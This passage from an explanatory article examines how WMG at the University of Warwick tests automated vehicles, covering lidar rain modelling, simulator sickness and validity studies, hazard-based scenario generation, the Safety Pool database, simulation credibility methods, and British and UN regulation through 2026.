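4. It compares the echo from the drops with the echo from the object. If the stronger one exceeds the sensor's detection threshold, the lidar reports a point at that distance. Otherwise it reports nothing.

The engineers tried this on a virtual scene with a car, a boulder and a building. In rain of 10 mm an hour, the lidar lost about 40% to 80% of its points between 50 and 100 metres, and at 50 mm an hour it lost 80% to 100%. Closer to the car, it recorded more points than in dry weather because it registered drops as objects. Raising the threshold removed these false points but also made the lidar miss more of the real objects. The model ran in real time alongside the 3xD's graphics, so the rain on the screen could match the rain affecting the lidar.

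This is useful for testing the software that interprets lidar data, but it does not test a car's own lidar, which would still detect the screen a few metres away. WMG had avoided the sensor problem of 2016 by replacing the sensor with a model, so the results can only be as good as the model. The engineers measured the effect of rain by comparing the model's output in rain with its output in dry weather, and they compared that effect only loosely with other people's measurements of real lidars. WMG later did more work on simulation credibility, which includes the question of whether such a match is close enough for a safety test.

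### Simulator sickness

Duff's nausea in 2016 was not unusual. *A Novel Method for Reducing Motion Sickness Susceptibility through Training Visuospatial Ability* (Smyth, Jennings and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule of thumb that about a quarter of participants drop out of driving simulator studies because of sickness, and cites studies that lost 59% and 71%. Because women are more prone to motion sickness than men, the participants who remain may not represent the public.

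Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce motion sickness with puzzles. They chose 20 people who had felt ill during an earlier drive in the 3xD and gave them paper exercises, such as imagining how a shape looks when rotated, for 15 minutes a day over 14 days. The volunteers then drove the same half-hour route again. Seven gave up early, compared with 13 on the first drive, and the average sickness score fell by 51%. In a separate trial on real roads, 15 people who did the puzzles felt 58% less sick on their second journey, while seven who did not felt about as sick as on their first. The University of Warwick announced that the training had been "proven" to reduce motion sickness by over 50%.

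The 3xD part of the study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the puzzles from that of a second drive. The selection is also a problem, because people picked for being unusually ill on one occasion will tend to be less ill on the next, whatever they do in between.

Wiesing, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Visuospatial Training Does Not Reduce Motion Sickness Susceptibility*, tested the idea again with 91 people, using virtual reality headsets and German versions of the same puzzles. They randomly assigned 46 people to do the puzzles and 45 to do nothing. Both groups felt considerably better on the second drive because they had got used to it, and the puzzles made no detectable difference. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Training of spatial cognitive abilities reduces symptoms of visually induced motion sickness*, reached the opposite conclusion with 43 people,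 so the question remains open. Still, the larger trial is the better guide to whether the Warwick exercises work, because it copied them.

Sickness also affects what researchers can learn about automated cars from a simulator. Irmak, de Winkel and Happee (2025), in *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*, tested 22 people with a headset and in a real car, and found that those more prone to sickness with the headset tended to be more prone to it in the car. A simulator study of whether passengers would accept a self-driving car may therefore lose, because of sickness, many of the people who would dislike riding in one.

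### Whether people behave the same way on a road

Even drivers who don't feel sick in a simulator may drive differently when nothing can hit them. Behavioural validity is the match between how people behave in a simulator and how they behave on a road. Spyridakos, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioural Validity of Driving Simulators for Prototype HMI Evaluation*, distinguish two levels. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if the numbers match those from the road, and relative validity if the differences between conditions match but the numbers do not. If drivers take four seconds over one touchscreen task and six over another in the simulator, but five and seven on the road, the simulator has only relative validity for task time.

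One study compared the University of Leeds driving simulator with a Jaguar Land Rover test track in Warwickshire. Drivers followed another car while doing three tasks on a tablet, such as choosing a song. They took about as long on the tasks and looked away from the road about as often in both places, but their speed varied significantly more in the simulator. Turning on the simulator's motion system did not change these conclusions.

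The comparison was small, with a different group of 11 people in each place after exclusions. Spyridakos and colleagues warn that failing to find a difference in a small sample does not prove that there is none. They add that more realistic equipment does not always produce more realistic behaviour, so the 3xD's surrounding screen and real car do not establish its validity on their own. They also reviewed earlier studies and found no type of simulator that achieved absolute validity for drivers' control of speed and following distance.

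Relative validity would be enough to support the trust experiment's claim that explanation reduces crashes. The 38% figure would need absolute validity, and it depends on how quickly people pressed a button when the danger was imaginary and the penalty was 10,000 points. Khastgir and colleagues acknowledge that their results would need to be checked separately on real roads. The sickness trials can't serve as that check, because the people in the simulator drove, while a different group on the road sat reading in the back seat. WMG was well placed to make a proper comparison for ordinary driving, since its simulator reproduced the campus roads outside the building.

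## From one simulator to shared scenarios and regulation, 2018 to 2026

In 2015 the Warwick group asked where engineers should test automated features. Three years later, for *The Science of Testing*, the same four researchers (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) interviewed 18 industry experts about what made testing difficult. Each expert had more than ten years' experience of developing and testing automotive systems. The interviews covered test methods and test scenarios. The researchers sorted the answers, which had little to do with facilities, into recurring themes.

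When the experts named the biggest challenge in test methods, two problems stood out: deciding what counts as a pass or a fail, and requirements that were often incomplete or inconsistent. The two are related, because a tester who doesn't know what the car should do can't mark the test. For example, a car that stopped for everyone on the pavement would meet a requirement to "avoid collisions". That requirement doesn't specify whether the car should slow down for a pedestrian standing at the kerb, or by how much.

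The experts said a good scenario tests a safety goal and the ways a system may fail. The researchers therefore proposed keeping the usual tests against requirements and adding "hazard-based testing", in which engineers work out how the system could become dangerous and then build tests around that. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems were across the industry. But the findings are easier to believe because they did nothing to promote the researchers' own simulator.

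### From a hazard to a pass criterion

Hazard-based testing has three steps: identify the hazards, create scenarios for them, and set the pass criteria. For the first step the group uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats safety as a control problem. Accidents happen when part of a system gives a wrong command, or the right one at the wrong time, often because its information about the world is wrong.

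Khastgir (2021), in *Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System*, applies the method to a low-speed driverless shuttle, or pod. One line of the analysis runs as follows:

1. **Hazard.** The pod fails to keep a safe distance from nearby objects, which can lead to a collision.
2. **Unsafe action.** For each command, the analysts consider what happens if it is missing, unwanted, badly timed or of the wrong duration. In this case the path-planning software does not brake, although the pod is moving and there is an obstacle in front of it.
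3. **Cause.** The planner's data show nothing in the pod's path because the obstacle detector has not reported the obstacle. One possible reason is that all the sensor feeds are late. The software checks whether the sensors agree with one another, and equally late sensors do agree, so the check finds nothing wrong.
4. **Scenario.** The engineers turn these circumstances into quantities they can vary: the pod's speed, the obstacle's position, the length of the delay and the type of sensor feed.
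5. **Pass criterion.** They negate the cause. To pass, the detector must report an obstacle that is in the pod's path.

If the pod is moving at 5 metres per second and its data are half a second old, it is 2.5 metres closer to the obstacle than the data show. A pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres per second is 75 centimetres further across, which may put them in front of the pod instead of at the kerb. Engineers would probably never discover this fault just by staging pedestrians stepping out, because finding it also requires delaying the signals.

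For this one pod, 12 control actions led to 70 unsafe actions, 250 parameters and more than 3,000 scenarios. Khastgir describes the aim as "smart" miles rather than many miles, in answer to the RAND calculation. The method also partly solves the experts' problem with pass marks, since each scenario comes with its own criterion. But the criterion in this example doesn't specify how quickly the detector must report the obstacle, so someone still has to choose that number. The analysis also depends on how well the analysts understand the system, and they can't test for a cause that nobody thought of.

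Accident records are another source of scenarios, as Esenturk, Khastgir and colleagues explain in *Analyzing Real-world Accidents for Test Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*. The records reveal dangers outside the vehicle that an analyst might overlook, but most of the accidents involve human drivers, so the records are unlikely to include a pod with delayed sensors. Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues (2024) generate scenarios from the rules of the road in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation*. This is useful because a rule about giving way describes both a situation and the correct behaviour in it.

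Engineers can also use an algorithm to search for dangerous scenarios. In *Simulation Verification & Validation*, a report that WMG wrote for the British self-driving organisation Zenzic, Zhang describes a simulated emergency-braking test in which a pedestrian crosses the road. In the first run the pedestrian reached the other side before the car arrived. The algorithm then made the car faster and the pedestrian slower, and shortened the distance between them, until a collision became likely.

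Such a search can end in a crash that no car could have avoided. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, a collision shows nothing about the quality of the braking system. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a critique from outside the Warwick group, objects that most methods for finding critical situations generate scenarios the vehicle cannot handle and then reject it unfairly. The objection is a good one, and the remedy is to work out first what a competent driver or an ideal vehicle could have done.

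### A quarter of a million scenarios

WMG and the company Deepen AI founded Safety Pool, a database in which developers, researchers and regulators can store and share scenarios. WMG reports in the University of Warwick's *Facilities and Equipment* that the database holds more than 270,000 scenarios and that over 150 organisations have signed up. Engineers can search for scenarios that match a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. A related tool, Safety Pool Studio, lets members of the public build scenarios from graphical blocks.

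A person couldn't sit through them all in the 3xD. If each scenario lasted one minute, the whole collection would take

270,000 ÷ 60 = 4,500 hours

or more than two years of 40-hour weeks. Developers change their software much more often than that, and some would want to repeat the tests after each change. A thousand copies of a software simulation running in parallel would finish in four and a half hours, even if none of them ran faster than real time.

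The size of the collection is a poor measure of how thorough it is. A scenario can give exact values, such as a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second, or ranges. A single scenario with four variable quantities and ten values for each produces 10,000 tests, but thousands of entries may be small variations on the same lane change. Engineers need a measure of coverage, the extent to which the tests represent the conditions the vehicle will meet. WMG's more recent projects include work on this.

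### What still needs a person or a car

*A system safety assurance framework*, a 2023 paper that Jennings co-wrote, extends hazard-based testing to the interaction between driver and vehicle by adding a model of what the driver believes. A driver might think, for instance, that the automation is still steering when it has switched itself off. Analysts can derive that scenario at a desk, but they need real people, not just software, to find out whether drivers understand a warning and how many notice in time.

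Khastgir's thesis, *Testing automated driving systems to calibrate drivers’ trust*, connects this work with the earlier experiment on trust. Hazard-based tests would establish a system's limits for use in the briefing. Researchers could then use a driving simulator to see how people act on that information.

Driving simulators also provide data about ordinary drivers. In i4Driving, a European project described in the University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives*, researchers use simulator experiments to build and check models of human driving. Those models can control the other cars in thousands of software tests, so a few dozen volunteers could contribute to far more tests than they could take part in themselves.

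Engineers need a real vehicle to test anything the models may have got wrong, such as radar echoes, tyre grip and delays between processors. Zhang recommends running many scenarios in simulation first, then repeating a small, interesting selection in the real world. This is economical, but if the simulation wrongly passes the car in a dangerous scenario, that scenario may never reach the test track. Engineers could reduce this risk by also repeating some randomly chosen scenarios that the car passed in simulation.

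The 3xD could still be useful for the questions about drivers, and perhaps for some of the tests that need a complete car. WMG still lists it among the facilities it offers for testing. The University of Warwick's *Test Environment* page lists the simulator as one option between pure software and public roads, and the group says it is studying which environment suits which purpose. Neither page describes a recent experiment in the simulator. WMG's description of CERTAIN, a European project that combines software, hardware-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop and road tests, doesn't mention the 3xD.

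### When to believe a simulation

Software testing is of little use if the simulated car brakes when the real one wouldn't. In August 2018 WMG began a project to study this problem with XPI Simulation, a maker of driving simulators owned by the defence and aerospace company Thales. According to the University of Warwick's *Formula 1 driving simulation technology* (2018), the partners wanted to know whether technology like that used to train racing drivers could help certify autonomous vehicles. They pointed to civil flight simulators, which authorities certify before pilots can use them for formal training.

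The comparison is helpful but incomplete. A flight simulator has to be realistic enough for a pilot's skills to carry over to an aircraft, whereas a simulator for validating a self-driving car has to give the car's software the right inputs. A scene that looks convincing to a person may still produce the wrong radar echo. WMG itself later noted that aviation had used simulators mainly to train pilots, and had not used them to prove the performance of automated systems.

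In 2022 WMG proposed a more specific method in the Zenzic report. Zhang separates the moving parts of a simulation into four levels: traffic as a whole, individual vehicles, the driving system's internal functions, and its sensors. Engineers should compare each level with the real world. For traffic, they can use the relation

volume = density × speed

Twenty vehicles per kilometre at 50 km/h give 1,000 vehicles an hour, and so do ten per kilometre at 100 km/h. A simulation that matched only the hourly count could therefore put a car in slow, dense traffic when the real traffic was fast and sparse. Engineers need to match at least two of flow, density and speed.

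The method for fixed scenery is more unusual:

1. A car with a lidar drives along a real street and records it as a cloud of points.
2. Software converts the cloud into a virtual street made of small cubes.
3. A virtual car with a simulated lidar follows the same route and produces a second cloud.
4. The software takes a random sample of points from each cloud, measures the distance between every pair, and divides the distances by the largest one in that cloud. It sorts the results into a histogram.
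5. It compares the two histograms column by column and adds up the differences:

D = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the heights of column i in the real and virtual histograms. A score of zero means the histograms are identical. More sample points make the score steadier, but the amount of computation increases quickly, since 1,000 points form about 500,000 pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million.

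The method is automatic and doesn't require engineers to line up the two clouds first, but it can miss some large errors. A mirror image of the street would score as a perfect match because the distances between its points are the same. A street at half size would too, because the software divides the distances by the largest one. The virtual street comes from the same scan that serves as the reference, so the comparison can't reveal an object that the first lidar failed to detect. It's a useful check on the conversion, but engineers would need other evidence before relying on the simulation for a safety decision.

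WMG's next proposal was broader. After a year of meetings with regulators, developers and others in road, air and sea transport, the University of Warwick's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023) called for a formal process to qualify virtual test environments. An environment would have to pass at three levels:

- **Performance.** Engineers send the same sensors along the same route in reality and in simulation, and compare the raw outputs. They also compare how other road users respond.
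- **Process.** Auditors examine how the developers built and checked the software.
- **Usage.** Auditors examine whether the people running the tests have the necessary expertise, and whether the documentation states what the environment can and cannot do.

WMG thought existing standards either ignored the performance level or gave too little detail on sensors and their surroundings. If a vehicle is supposed to work in rain, the simulation must reproduce the effect of rain on its sensors. The lidar rain model that WMG engineers had built for the 3xD would not have met this requirement on its published evidence, because they had mainly compared simulated rain with simulated dry weather.

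Even a close match between sensor outputs may not be enough for a neural network, which can react to image differences a person would never notice. WMG now has a £500,000 project to measure this. According to the project's description, there is still no standard way to quantify how faithful synthetic data are.

### Checking the data with Wayve

DriveSafeAI, a research project costing about £1.9 million, paired WMG with Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving software. Wayve uses end-to-end machine learning, in which one network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Such a system may have no separate obstacle detector to analyse, so it is difficult to trace a fault to one component, as in the pod example.

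The project's main published result is OASISS, a framework for examining the data used for training and testing. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes three steps. First, engineers check whether the data cover all the relevant conditions. A car that isn't designed for snow but will operate in London still needs snowy scenarios, because it occasionally snows there. Next, they check whether the proportions are right, for instance whether the data reflect how much rain falls in the area. Finally, the developer can argue that the system is safe despite any remaining gaps.

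This gives regulators something they can examine without understanding how the network works internally. But a car trained on suitable data may still drive badly. It may handle rain poorly, for example, even after training on the right amount of it. The university's announcement goes too far when it says that the framework will determine whether a system is safe enough for the road. It reports no failure rates for a Wayve car.

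Matching a dataset to real driving also conflicts somewhat with hazard-based testing, which deliberately includes many dangerous events even though they are rare on the road. Developers probably need both kinds of test data, but they should not use the hazard-based kind to estimate how often the car will crash in normal service.

### The rules in late 2026

By 2022 Jennings's public comments had moved from the simulator to regulation. In the 2018 announcement with XPI, he called partnerships between universities and industry, with government support, the best way to overcome the challenges ahead. In May 2022 WMG quoted him as saying that the group was using its research to help create a regulatory environment that would allow commercial innovation while "crucially preventing the introduction of unsafe technologies". He remains Pro-Dean for research and co-authored the 2024 paper on rules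 of the road. Khastgir, now a professor and head of safe autonomy, has made most of the group's more recent public comments on regulation.

By 2022 WMG's research had contributed to 13 national and international standards. One of them, ISO 22737, covers low-speed automated driving on set routes. A Transport Canada official told WMG that the country's shuttle trials would have been "fundamentally impossible" without that standard. This comment is a partner's testimonial, but it concerns an actual decision about whether vehicles were roadworthy.

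Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The Act sets a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark for safety and leaves the detail to secondary legislation and a Statement of Safety Principles. That statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In Highways News' *WMG expert says AV sector "still learning"*, Khastgir welcomed the government's later target of the end of 2027 for fully self-driving vehicles.

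He has been less satisfied with the benchmark. In PAVE's *WMG Professor shares expertise on Automated Vehicles with MPs*, he calls it "good for philosophy" but lacking in technical detail. He has a point, because a test engineer can't measure carefulness directly. Two cars might both avoid a cyclist, one with two metres to spare and the other with thirty centimetres, and the engineer needs to know whether the second has passed. WMG and the testing company IDIADA are developing measurable criteria in a project called DORA. In effect, they are still working on the first problem the 18 experts raised in 2018.

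Safety Pool's role in British approval is also mostly still to come. WMG says that regulators "will" use the database for type approval, the official confirmation that a vehicle design meets the rules. The Vehicle Certification Agency has paid WMG to work on choosing scenarios and measuring coverage, and to prepare training for the agency's engineers. This is serious preparation, but it doesn't show that the agency has yet approved a vehicle using Safety Pool scenarios.

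International rules moved faster, and on 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They consist of UN Regulation 185 and a companion global technical regulation. Britain developed the technical regulation with China, the European Union, the United States, Canada and Japan, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Reports differ on when the rules take effect. Autonomous Vehicle International gave a date about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027.

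Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, provide structured evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it after release. Their test environments, including virtual ones, must also "meet strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). Simulation is part of the evidence, alongside track and road tests. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Khastgir said that WMG research helped to inform the rules. He expected Britain to be among the first countries to apply them, with passenger trials due later that year.

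The rules set a common way to present a safety case but leave much of the assessment to judgement. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft rules rely on safety assurance and set no explicit performance metrics. This makes sense for vehicles as different as a campus pod and a motorway lorry, but it also means that two authorities could examine similar evidence and reach different decisions.

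So the industry now has much of the standard process that the Warwick group found missing in 2015, but some important parts remain unsettled:

| What the process has to settle | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| How to describe operating conditions and scenarios | Published standards and shared formats exist |
| Which scenarios to run | Shared databases exist, but the selection depends on the vehicle and its intended conditions |
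| When to trust a simulation | UN rules require evidence of credibility, while guidance is still developing |
| What counts as a pass | The benchmark is a competent human driver, with no generally agreed way to measure it |

UN officials were still drafting guidance for the new rules in 2026, with a revised version due at a meeting in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A separate UN workshop considered whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in vehicle regulations more generally. GlobalAutoRegs lists questions the workshop left open, including how to define levels of credibility, how much safety margin to allow for a simulation's errors, and what qualifications officials should have to assess simulations.
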